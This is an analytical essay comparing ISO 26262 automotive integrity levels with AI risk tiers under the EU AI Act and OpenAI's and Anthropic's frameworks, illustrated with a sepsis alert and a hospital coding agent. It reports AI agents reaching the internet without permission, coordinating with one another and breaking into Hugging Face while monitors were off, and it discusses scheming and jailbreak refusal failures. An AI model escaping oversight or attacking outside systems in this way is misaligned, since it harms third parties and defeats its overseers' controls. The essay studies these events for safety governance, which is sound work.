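The ratings add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which gives ASIL B, the same level as a failed brake light. This level covers only the fault. At the setting Wong and colleagues used to compare hospitals, the model misses 40% of sepsis cases while working as designed. A carmaker would handle such misses under ISO 21448.

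Another rater could reasonably disagree with each of the three ratings.

| Change | Argument for it | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 to S2 | Nine in ten patients survived | 7 | A |
| E3 to E2 | Only a few hours of hospital care come just before sepsis | 7 | A |
| E3 to E4 | A large hospital has new cases every day | 9 | C |
| C2 to C1 | Experienced staff catch nearly every case unaided | 7 | A |
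| C2 to C3 | Staff have come to rely on the alert | 9 | C |
| E4 and C3 together | Both of the above | 10 | D |
| E2 and C1 together | Both of the above | 6 | QM |

Moving one rating by one class shifts the level by one step. Moving two can take it up to D or down to QM.

The exposure rows differ because exposure can be measured by share of scores or by frequency of cases, not because the data are bad. Based on the study's accuracy figures, roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the model's scores fall within the four hours before sepsis, which is E2. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems, had 1,850 cases in about 385 days, nearly five a day, which is E4.

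Neighbouring exposure classes are a factor of ten apart, so a modest measurement error usually doesn't change a rating. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives black ice on a bridge as an example of a real difference in exposure, since it is more likely in Manitoba than in Florida. But raters who disagree about what to count can easily reach ratings a factor of ten apart from the same records.

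Results on *SAFARI*, the hazard-analysis benchmark, suggest that one weak rating can make the final ASIL much less accurate. The simple non-AI rules beat 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but lost to all 18 on exposure, which they base only on the type of road and whether weather or visibility is poor. They beat only five on the ASIL.

### Second illustration: a coding agent with network access

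Suppose a hospital uses a coding agent to maintain the program through which doctors order drugs. The agent can run commands and reach the internet. The hazardous event is that the agent makes a harmful change to the live program and nobody reverses it in time. Severity is S3, since a wrong dose can kill. If the same agent were working on a video game, severity would be S0.

Exposure is E4 when measured by session, which is a closer counterpart of a drive than a single action is. Anthropic's study of its agents estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) were irreversible. If a session has 100 actions and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of sessions contain at least one irreversible action. Measured as a share of actions, exposure would be E2. Otten and colleagues, who relate their own scale for language models to the automotive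 factors, interpret exposure as how often and how widely people use the model, which also points to E4 for a popular agent.

Controllability is C3. In the same study, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, which would fall short of the 90% that C2 requires even if those people caught every mistake. People were also less involved in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%). When Anthropic tested people directly, the people rejected only about one in seven dangerous commands.

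The ratings sum to 10, so the agent gets ASIL D, but the evidence is weak. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the tool calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person checked the work later or whether an action was only simulated. An irreversible action can also be as harmless as an email to a customer, so the share of actions that could hurt a patient is probably far below 0.8%.

The bigger difficulty is that the hospital can change the level by changing how it uses the agent.

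| How the hospital uses the agent | E | C | Level at S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an isolated copy, with a tested way to undo changes and live access less than once a year | E1 | C1 | QM |
| Live access a few times a year, with a reviewer who has caught planted errors in tests | E2 | C2 | A |
| Live access a few times a year, with no effective review | E2 | C3 | B |
| Live access every month, with no effective review | E3 | C3 | C |
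| Live access in every session, with no effective review | E4 | C3 | D |

With severity fixed at S3, the twelve combinations of exposure and controllability yield every outcome from QM to D, so an agent cannot be assigned a level if both are unknown. Knowing only one of them is not enough either. An exposure of E4, for example, still leaves B, C or D.

The alert's level was uncertain too, but a hospital could settle it by agreeing on what to count and testing how well staff cope without alerts. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't do this, because exposure and controllability vary between customers. Lohn notes that restricting where a system operates lowers exposure, for example by keeping self-driving cars in sunny, dry places. A hospital can restrict its agent similarly, but a developer that imposed such limits on every customer would be selling a much narrower product.

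### The same two cases under the AI Act and an OpenAI threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the sepsis alert is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which is likely for software that guides urgent treatment. It would be high-risk even in a hospital with hardly any sepsis and excellent nurses. Writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the coding agent has no high-risk duties unless its provider presents it as suitable for a use that is listed. The developer of the model inside the agent may have separate duties if that model poses systemic risk.

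OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity puts the alert and the agent in the opposite order. The alert is a statistical model of patient records and can't write an exploit, so it is far below High. The agent has the same level as its underlying model. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, the agent is above High both in the isolated copy and on the live system.

| | Automotive table | EU AI Act | OpenAI's High cyber threshold |
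|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | B, or A to C if one rating moves a class | High-risk, if it is a medical device needing outside assessment | Not reached |
| Coding agent | D as rated, QM to D across deployments | Not high-risk, unless its provider presents it for a listed use | Depends on the model inside |

A hospital that relied only on the Act would examine the alert closely and barely examine the agent, while one that relied only on OpenAI's threshold would do the reverse. Of the three, only the automotive table gives a result that depends on what the hospital itself does, so it doesn't assign the agent a single tier.

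Fixed definitions make ratings steadier only until someone rewrites the definitions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2023 definition of High, which required exploits "against hardened targets without human intervention". Since April 2025, High has covered attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical has covered attacks on hardened ones. An agent that could carry out whole attacks on moderately protected networks, but nothing harder, would have been below High under the 2023 definition and at High under the 2025 one, without any change in the agent.

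### Numbers first, then scenarios, then capabilities

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers by expected harm and proposes three ways of setting them, in order of preference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo in June 2025, drawing on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

Where estimates are possible, they want quantitative tiers. A risk manager estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then looks up the tier on a grid. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second might not be.

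MetroHealth has nearly five sepsis cases a day, and its alert catches 60% of them, or about three. If a prompt response saves 3.3 patients in 100, a silent failure would cause about one death every ten days, or three a month. The confidence interval on the 3.3 gives a range of 1.5 to 4.4 deaths a month. If a regulator drew its lines at one and ten deaths a month, the alert would fall in the middle tier across that whole range. The hospital would still have to estimate how often the alert fails and how long the failure goes unnoticed, two factors that carmakers leave out of an ASIL.

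Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good candidate for quantitative risk estimates. Organisations already report attacks, so there is a baseline, and minor harms should come before major ones because attacks succeed against weak systems before hardened ones. This makes the coding agent a more promising candidate than a biology model. But the published rates of agents attacking outsiders come largely from tests with some safeguards switched off, so nobody can yet quantify the risk from the hospital's agent.

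Where numerical ratings don't work, the memo recommends scenario tiers. Risk managers choose a core set of representative scenarios, then make the complete scenario the top tier and partial versions of the harm the lower tiers. For the coding agent, the complete scenario might be a break-in that disrupts another organisation's services, and a partial one might be an agent that gets onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw agents get onto the internet this way in late May 2026, more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. A scenario tier would have called for a higher rating at that point, if somebody had written the scenario down and the team had known about it. The approach is weaker for pandemics, because a model that helps with nine steps of making a pathogen may cause no visible harm until somebody completes the tenth.

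In the memo, capability tiers are the last resort because a model's abilities can be very uneven, tests show only the least a model can do, and a capability score doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Developers have mostly gone straight to capability tiers. Koessler and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the memo, also advised relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. The two positions are closer than they look, because the memo describes a standard to work towards, with capability tests expected to remain the baseline.

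The last step in the memo's order is a little odd because it reserves capability tiers for risks where nobody can write a scenario, but a developer usually needs a scenario to know which capability matters. Google, for example, starts from foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the capabilities they require. If nobody can describe how a harm would happen, a capability test may well measure the wrong thing.

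### Safety buffers

The memo also proposes safety buffers, sized to the measurement error, so that the error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier. The alert's central estimate is three deaths a month, and the top of the interval is 4.4. If a tier began at four, the buffer would put the alert in that tier.

The ASIL table has no buffers. At the health system where 7.1% of visits involved sepsis, exposure is E3. A buffer that increased that figure by half, to 10.7%, would move exposure to E4 and raise the alert's rating there from ASIL B to ASIL C.

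Buffers become unworkable when the error is very large. The estimate of biological attacks combined the laboratory trial with a guess at the number of groups. The top of its range was about 350 times the bottom, and about 19 times the middle (on a multiplicative scale). If tiers are a factor of ten apart, a 19-fold buffer moves every system up by at least one tier, and often by two. When the error is roughly that large, the memo's scenarios become more useful than its numbers.

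Caputo and colleagues want higher tiers to have larger buffers and to require stronger proof before anyone shrinks them. This would make it harder to leave a dangerous tier than a mild one, which seems right as long as the tests can improve enough to provide that proof.

### Rules for doubtful ratings

Under ISO 26262, engineers who have reasonable doubt about a rating choose the more cautious class. AI developers have a similar rule for capability thresholds, and OpenAI applied it when it couldn't yet rule out that Astra was Critical.

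However, engineers apply their rule to each rating, so caution can accumulate. If the alert's raters doubt both exposure and controllability, they choose E4 and C3, and the level rises from B to D. Each class represents about a factor of ten, so they have assumed roughly a hundred times more harm than their best estimate. Developers apply their rule only once, when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

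The automotive rule does give the coding agent a tier. If exposure and controllability are unknown, the cautious classes are E4 and C3, and any agent that could conceivably kill someone, including this one, gets D. A company with 40 such agents can't tell from the ratings which to fix first.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* treats exposure as substantial even if only Google DeepMind's own staff use the model, because their work affects so many others. It doesn't assume high controllability, partly because scheming is covert by definition and partly because human reviewers tire of alerts and trust automated output too readily. The outside reviewers noted that a similar profile in cars or aircraft would bring the strictest requirements. They didn't claim a precise level, but they gave reasons that Google DeepMind could answer with evidence.

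The developers' rule has a different weakness: its result depends on the quality of the tests. Once a model gets full marks on a test, that test can no longer rule anything out, so a developer with easy tests will reach "cannot rule out" sooner than one with hard tests, even for the same model. In February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to clear its models of the research threshold, and the policy it published that month attached weaker consequences to crossing a threshold. The rule works best as a temporary measure. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra first, then gathered better evidence over the following weeks. That evidence could have lowered the rating, but it confirmed it.

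### What over-rating costs

A rating that is too high wastes money and time on unnecessary tests and development work, as the cruise-control study pointed out, and it can also reduce safety. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the same Epic model at one alert setting. Only 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, and when the researchers counted individual scores instead of patients, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. They considered this unsustainable in routine care and warned of alert fatigue. If a hospital makes the alert more sensitive as a precaution, its staff may learn to ignore it, which makes controllability worse for the patients who do have sepsis.

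Delaying an alert can also lead to deaths. By the earlier estimate, a hospital of MetroHealth's size that has no alert and waits a year for one built to a higher level loses about 35 patients whom the alert could have saved. It would lose the same number if an installed alert failed silently for a year, ignoring any added harm from staff having come to depend on it. Waiting a year for stricter development is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than a year of silent failure over the product's life. The estimate of 35 is based on an association that may not be causal, but the comparison holds for any number.

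For the coding agent, the benefits of early use are harder to count. Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to consider the benefits society loses when a developer holds a system back. They admit that these are diffuse and hard to compare with deaths, and suggest focusing on harm until the measurements improve. This is practical, but it treats the lost benefits as zero in the meantime, which favours higher ratings.

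How much doubt should trigger the higher tier depends on what each mistake costs. If unnecessary safeguards cost *K*, missing safeguards cost *L*, and the chance that the system belongs in the higher tier is *p*, then choosing the lower tier has an expected cost of *pL* and choosing the higher tier has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. The higher tier is the better choice when *p* is greater than *K*/(*K* + *L*). If the safeguards cost $10 million and their absence would cost $1 billion, a 1% chance is enough, so "cannot rule out" is a sensible rule for a model that might help with a catastrophic attack. For the alert, where waiting and failing cost about the same, the better choice is the tier more likely to be correct.

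A developer, though, pays for the extra testing and loses the sales, while most of the damage from a low rating falls on other people. If the developer bears $50 million of a $1 billion loss, accepting the higher tier is worthwhile for it under the formula only when the chance exceeds about 17%, compared with 1% for society as a whole.

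## Setting requirements for each tier

A tier affects safety only through the work that follows from it. After an engineer rates a brake controller ASIL D, or a company rates a model Critical, somebody still has to decide what people must build, test or stop doing as a result.

### Method tables

The software part of ISO 26262 lists development methods in tables, with one column for each level from A to D. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 such methods in the standard's first edition, 34 for single units of code and 41 for the architecture that connects them. Each cell holds one of three marks: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. This row comes from the table on handling errors:

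| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |

Independent parallel redundancy means computing the same result in two separate ways at once, so that an error in one shows up as a disagreement. Carmakers can leave it out of software at level A or B. "Graceful degradation", such as losing anti-lock braking but keeping ordinary braking, becomes highly recommended at level C, one level earlier than redundancy. Some ratings are the same at every level, such as the "+" for codes that correct corrupted data.

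A carmaker that replaces a "highly recommended" method with another has to record why the substitute meets the same requirement. An assessor can therefore ask to see either the two computations or the written reason. Deciding whether the two computations are separate enough still takes judgment.

### Failure rates for hardware

ISO 26262 also gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint. Failures that violate a safety goal should occur less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour at level D and less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour at levels C and B, though the figure for B is only a recommendation. The standard gives no figure for level A. Lohn lists about 10⁻⁶, which continues the pattern, and relies on that value when he says the lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter than aviation's least strict one. Measured from B, the lowest level with a target in the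 standard, the factor is ten thousand.

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours. A million cars exactly at this limit, each driven 300 hours a year, would have about three such failures a year in total. No carmaker could confirm such a low rate by driving prototypes, because showing it with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand cars driven nonstop. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts and how faults combine.

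These targets don't cover programming errors, and they wouldn't cover an AI model's wrong answers, which occur even when the chips work correctly. The method tables are therefore the half of the standard that matters for AI.

### What a high AI tier triggers

Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, give instructions to the organisations that use the system, and allow for human oversight. They must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions. An outsider can check whether the provider declares a figure and whether the system reaches it, but can't tell from the Act whether 90% is enough for a tool that ranks job applicants. The European standards meant to supply such details are late.

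Sovrano and Masetti compared the 2021 proposal for the Act with IEC 61508 and concluded that the proposal focused on transparency, while the standard focused on safety. Under IEC 61508, companies analyse hardware statistically and run structured tests, and an outside institution does the assessment. Under the proposal, as they read it, a provider described the system in general terms and filled in a form for an EU database. The contrast is a little unfair because the Act also requires outside assessment for some high-risk products, but it does require more description than measurement.

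The requirements in developers' frameworks range from fairly concrete to very loose, sometimes within one table. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own plan for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions only for trusted users, payments for finding weaknesses, and security controls. For novel weapons, it plans to extend the same protections to more uses. For AI that automates research, it plans central logs of all critical development work, ambitious security projects, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. For AI that could sabotage important work, it plans only to describe the systems, the monitoring and the overall risk in its reports.

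One of these promises has a baseline, because the classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers". A tester with access to both could run the same attacks on each and compare the results.

Anthropic published much more detail in October 2024, when it released a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to model weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Company computers would run only approved software. Fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders. An auditor could check each of these controls without any theory of AI risk. Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future levels and preferred to focus on the argument a developer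 should make about its risk.

The objection to lists is reasonable, because a list written for chatbots in 2024 would have been little use for a thousand agents passing messages to one another. But Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" at every threshold, and there is no set standard for what counts as strong. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would ideally have third parties judge the arguments.

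*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests how much confidence a strong argument would need in each of its components. Its example is a small piece of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks, made up of seven components. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needs about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 20 components, each would need 99.7%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold, so separate arguments for the same claim would lower these figures. Even 95% confidence leaves a one in twenty chance that the conclusion is wrong, and a company could call an argument strong at 80%.

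According to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, a High rating requires OpenAI to tighten its security, guard against misuse after release, help defenders prepare for similar attacks, and guard against deceptive behavior by the model itself when staff use it heavily for internal research. Below High, OpenAI can release a model without significant safeguards, whereas a carmaker's duties grow in smaller steps from QM to D.

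| Requirement | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262: two separate computations at D | Whether the design has them, or a written reason for a substitute | Whether they are independent enough |
| ISO 26262: hardware failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour at D | The calculation and the data on the parts | Whether the data fit real driving |
| AI Act: appropriate accuracy | Whether the provider declares a figure and the system reaches it | Which figure is appropriate |
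| Anthropic: classifiers as robust as the first generation | Results of the same attacks on both, with access | Which attacks to use |
| Anthropic's recommendation: a strong argument about catastrophic harm | The published reasoning | How strong it has to be |
| OpenAI: protection against a misbehaving model at High | Little, without OpenAI's help | When the requirement applies |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

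The last row of the table caused a public argument. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High in cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI lacked the required safeguards against misalignment for its internal use of the model. According to Nolan, OpenAI answered that those safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this autonomy.

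The two sides agreed on the rating but disagreed about what it required. In a car, people might well argue over whether a function deserves an ASIL D rating, but once it has one, the D column in the standard's tables shows which methods apply.

OpenAI's reading makes some engineering sense, since a model that can't stay on track beyond a short task has less scope to work against the company using it. But others should be able to check any condition that releases a company from a duty, and "extended periods" doesn't specify a number of hours. OpenAI also seems to have applied a more lenient test here than it applies to capability thresholds. It has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability.

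The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents reportedly worked on their own for days, and one of their underlying models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already treating as High. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is persuasive for those models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

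Johnson and others also thought the models had reached Critical, where OpenAI has pledged to halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet that level. Under a literal reading of the pledge, OpenAI could resume development once it had written the standards, before it had met them. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical rating and pointed to its continuing review.

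### When rivals do less

A carmaker still has to meet level D even if a competitor sells carelessly made brakes. AI developers have given themselves more flexibility. A clause in OpenAI's policy lets it relax safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since version 3.0, its firm commitments to delay have depended on what competitors do.

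| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
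| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automating AI research, so neither commitment to delay covers a model that crosses only a weapons threshold. The table also omits what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic could delay in that case, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

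Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a commitment is in force. The first two commitments depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. However, if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires Anthropic to analyse the competition in its risk report and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

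Conditions like these keep a careful developer from falling behind alone, but if every developer makes its restraint conditional on everyone else's, one careless company releases all the others from their commitments. A shared standard with legal force avoids this, because no developer's duty depends on a competitor's behaviour. ISO 26262 is voluntary, but it gets some of that force from liability law.

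### Methods that don't fit a trained model

Many of the methods in the carmakers' tables assume code written by a programmer, so an AI developer couldn't adopt the tables unchanged. Salay and colleagues checked whether each of the 34 unit-level methods would work on a component that has learned its behaviour from data, and found that about 40%, or roughly 14, don't apply at all. A rule against reusing a variable name for different purposes, for example, has no meaning for a neural network. Other methods need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, because people can't usefully read millions of numerical weights. Tests that treat the component as a closed box carry over unchanged, and so does deliberately injecting faults, for instance by breaking connections in the network.

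Most of the highly recommended methods that carry over to AI are for the lower integrity levels, so ISO 26262 is least helpful for the most dangerous functions. This count is based on the standard's 2011 edition. ISO/PAS 8800 has since covered AI components in vehicles, but developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent standard.

The missing specification is a harder problem than the missing methods. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of the work against that specification. A training set contains only examples, and Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian. They suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. A similar rule for an AI agent that issues refunds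 would be "never refund more than €50". A partial specification is much harder to write for a chatbot that must help a biology student but refuse a poisoner who asks nearly the same question.

Retraining also makes earlier safety evidence hard to reuse. Retraining on the same data can produce a different network, and even a slight change to the data can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily. A carmaker that changes one module can keep most of its earlier safety work, but a developer that retrains a model may have to repeat much of the assessment.

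Salay and colleagues propose writing requirements in terms of a method's purpose and maturity. Instead of the rule about variable names, the standard would require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer. This is a sensible compromise between a rigid list and an open-ended argument, but somebody has to decide which techniques are accepted. In the car industry committees do this, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves.

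IEC 61508 advises against AI from SIL 2 upwards because, according to Sovrano and Masetti, AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, free of built-in design faults, simple, predictable and testable. They find standards for railways, machinery and industrial processes just as strict. The only safety standard they know of that allows AI is ISO 26262, and it does so because it doesn't mention AI. A carmaker may therefore use a neural network in a level D function, but must then satisfy tables that were not written for neural networks.

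### What testing can and can't show

If nobody can verify how a model was built, testing has to supply most of the evidence. By Lohn's 2020 figures, the best image classifiers, processing ten images a second, failed at about 360,000 times the rate that aviation's least strict level allows. If they had improved a hundredfold since then, their failure rate would still be 3,600 times too high.

Newer figures for safeguards look better on the scale that IEC 61508 uses for protection systems that rarely have to act. Such a system may fail in up to one use in ten at SIL 1, and in up to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, which would just reach SIL 1. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 11% of dangerous commands, which would narrowly miss SIL 1. This comparison makes both safeguards look better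 than they are, because the scale is for systems that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, whereas an attacker can try again within seconds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would more likely than not succeed.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. In the most critical systems, engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion uses, and to show that with 95% confidence, testers need about three billion uses without a failure. A thousand copies of a model, each answering ten questions a second, would get through three billion in three and a half days, but someone has to supply three billion questions that resemble real use and judge every answer. At one second per answer, the judging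 would take one person 95 years without a break. If the developer changes the model in response to a failure, the count starts again.

Aircraft makers and other industries close this gap by understanding almost completely how a system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for current AI, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. They compare this layered approach to how carmakers use software with no ASIL in critical systems. They also see merit in making the model itself more reliable, and expect most real systems to need both approaches.

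### Two B parts in place of one D

Under a rule called decomposition, ISO 26262 lets carmakers build a dependable system from less dependable parts. According to Lohn, two independent, redundant parts at level B can together meet a level D requirement, and a level A part with a level B part can meet a level C requirement. The parts' levels add up to the required level if A through D count as 1 through 4. The carmaker must still test the combined system at the original level.

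The rule depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose each of two parts fails on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same trip once in a million. If a tenth of each part's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power supply, both fail about once in 10,000 trips, a hundred times as often. If all the causes are shared, the second part adds no protection. Engineers therefore try to give the parts separate sensors, power supplies and code.

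Two copies of one AI model are close to the worst case for redundancy. They learned the same mistakes from the same data, so a prompt that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Random variation in their answers may sometimes make them disagree, which catches some random errors but not the ones they share.

Using different models should help, and Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets. They also note that networks with very different structures can behave alike, so their failures should be tested for independence. If two models each miss ten attacks out of 100 and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past both. If eight get past both, the second model has hardly helped. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that even a person and a classifier can miss some of the same attacks.

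Lohn raises the same concern about a whole fleet. Human drivers and pilots differ from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. Cars that all run a single model lack that protection, although the developer can test the model far more thoroughly than anyone could test every pilot. Unlike brake circuits, AI agents can also cooperate, so a second agent is a poor check on the first if the two can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

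ISO 26262 also allows a split in which one part carries the whole D requirement and the other needs only QM, which is more promising for AI. In a hospital that uses a coding agent, the agent could be the QM part. The D part could be a short conventional program that blocks all changes to the live drug-ordering system without a pharmacist's signed approval. Engineers could verify that program with ordinary methods and would need to assume very little about the agent. The hospital would still depend on the pharmacist to spot a bad change.

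A simple guard works when the danger must pass through a point it can check, such as a payment, a file or a network connection, but not when the danger is in the meaning of the text. A guard that decides whether a question about viruses comes from a student or an attacker needs to understand language, so it will probably be another AI model that makes its own mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby face the same problem with self-driving cars, whose guards often need AI to see the road. They suggest checking each guard with a simpler one, until one is simple enough for engineers to verify. Nobody has yet found a convincing final guard for conversations about viruses.

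### Should frontier AI have standard levels?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues for standard levels partly because they would clarify the process and the measures that developers follow. Other industries derive detailed safety requirements from regulations and standards, and the paper counts their absence among the main obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. It also criticises developers for collecting most of their evidence just before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the case for its safety. An integrity level likewise sets the rigour of the work from the start.

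Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, show what a standard might contain without copying the method tables. They first set a risk tolerance, for instance at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They then define pairs of thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is, measured for example by its score on hacking tasks, and one for how well its safeguards work. If a model reaches the first threshold, its safeguards must reach the second. If they can't, development stops until they can, regardless of what competitors do.

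In a simplified example, society tolerates one extra successful attack a year and a model without safeguards would add 20, so the safeguards must stop at least 95% of them. If the next model would add 40, they must stop 97.5%. If the best available safeguards stop 91.5%, the developer can't release any model that would add more than about 12 attacks without them. Campos and colleagues think this last situation is typical, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and developers can mainly vary the capabilities.

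An outsider could check both measurements, which is a large improvement on asking for a "strong argument". The number of attacks is less reliable because it has to come from a model of the risk. If a developer estimated 20 attacks a year and the true figure were 200, its safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of them, and meeting its 95% target would allow ten extra attacks a year. Campos and colleagues would ask experts to link test scores to real attacks, for example by identifying the task a model must master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They want regulators to set the tolerance, as in aviation, and developers to publish their own until then.

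The long-standing reservations about integrity levels would apply to AI too. One is that a software level sets how much effort developers must make, but nobody can calculate the failure rate that results. Carmakers at least have long experience with code reviews and unit tests, while AI developers would be standardising methods that are a few years old.

Levels also apply to single functions or parts. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many disasters, including the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, came from unexpected interactions among parts that met their requirements, or from such interactions combined with a faulty part. Giving an AI model a high level wouldn't prevent failures caused by how a customer connects it to other software. A checklist can also turn into what safety engineers call paper safety, where a company completes the documents without learning anything about the hazard.

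These doubts apply most to a full set of method tables for frontier AI, since nobody knows which training methods should be rated "++" against deception. They apply less to standards for controls that people already understand, such as two-person approval for access to model weights, or a rule that monitoring must run whenever a company tests a High model's attack skills. Neither control depends on a theory of how models think. OpenAI's monitors were off during the July evaluations, and an assessor checking the system logs against a one-line requirement could have found that out before the agents reached Hugging Face.

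## Reviewing a rating and revising it

An engineer's ASIL and a developer's capability rating are both judgments, so someone other than the rater should check them. They can also go out of date when the product changes or experience contradicts them.

### How carmakers check an ASIL

Engineers record the situations they considered, the class they chose for each rating, and their reasons. Anyone who doubts that drivers could cope with a fault can look up the claim and ask for the evidence. Under ISO 26262, colleagues first verify that the analysis is complete and matches the description of the item. Then another reviewer carries out a confirmation review. This reviewer may work for the same company, but must be from a department that is separate from the raters' in management, resources and authority to release the product.

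For most other work, the required independence of the reviewers rises with the ASIL, but the hazard analysis always requires the highest level, even if the result is QM. Otherwise, engineers who wrongly rated a dangerous function QM would also avoid the review that could catch the mistake. OpenAI made roughly this error in July 2026, when it ran models without monitors because it had underestimated them.

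When a carmaker changes a system, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) lets engineers tailor the repeated safety work to the change. New surroundings can also change the risk, even if the code stays the same. For example, if a carmaker moves a brake controller from a family car to a delivery van, the driver may reverse near pedestrians more often and the vehicle may hit them harder. However, the 2018 edition exempts systems that were already in production or development when it was published, so a new edition doesn't by itself reopen old ratings.

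Carmakers also have to monitor vehicles in use, and the data can contradict a rating. In the earlier example of a car that loses its brakes with a pedestrian behind it, the C2 rating led to ASIL B. Suppose records later show 40 such faults, and people avoided harm in only 30 of them. If the true rate of avoidance were 90%, the lowest that C2 allows, the chance of a result this bad would be about 1 in 200. C3 would then be the better rating, and the level would rise to ASIL C. The engineers would first need to check how the faults were recorded, because drivers who cope with a fault may never report it.

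Trained raters disagree even when they look at the same evidence. For example, pairs of clinicians who rated OpenAI's models on mental health conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were only about halfway from chance to full agreement. If they approved most answers, chance agreement would be higher, and their agreement would exceed it by less.

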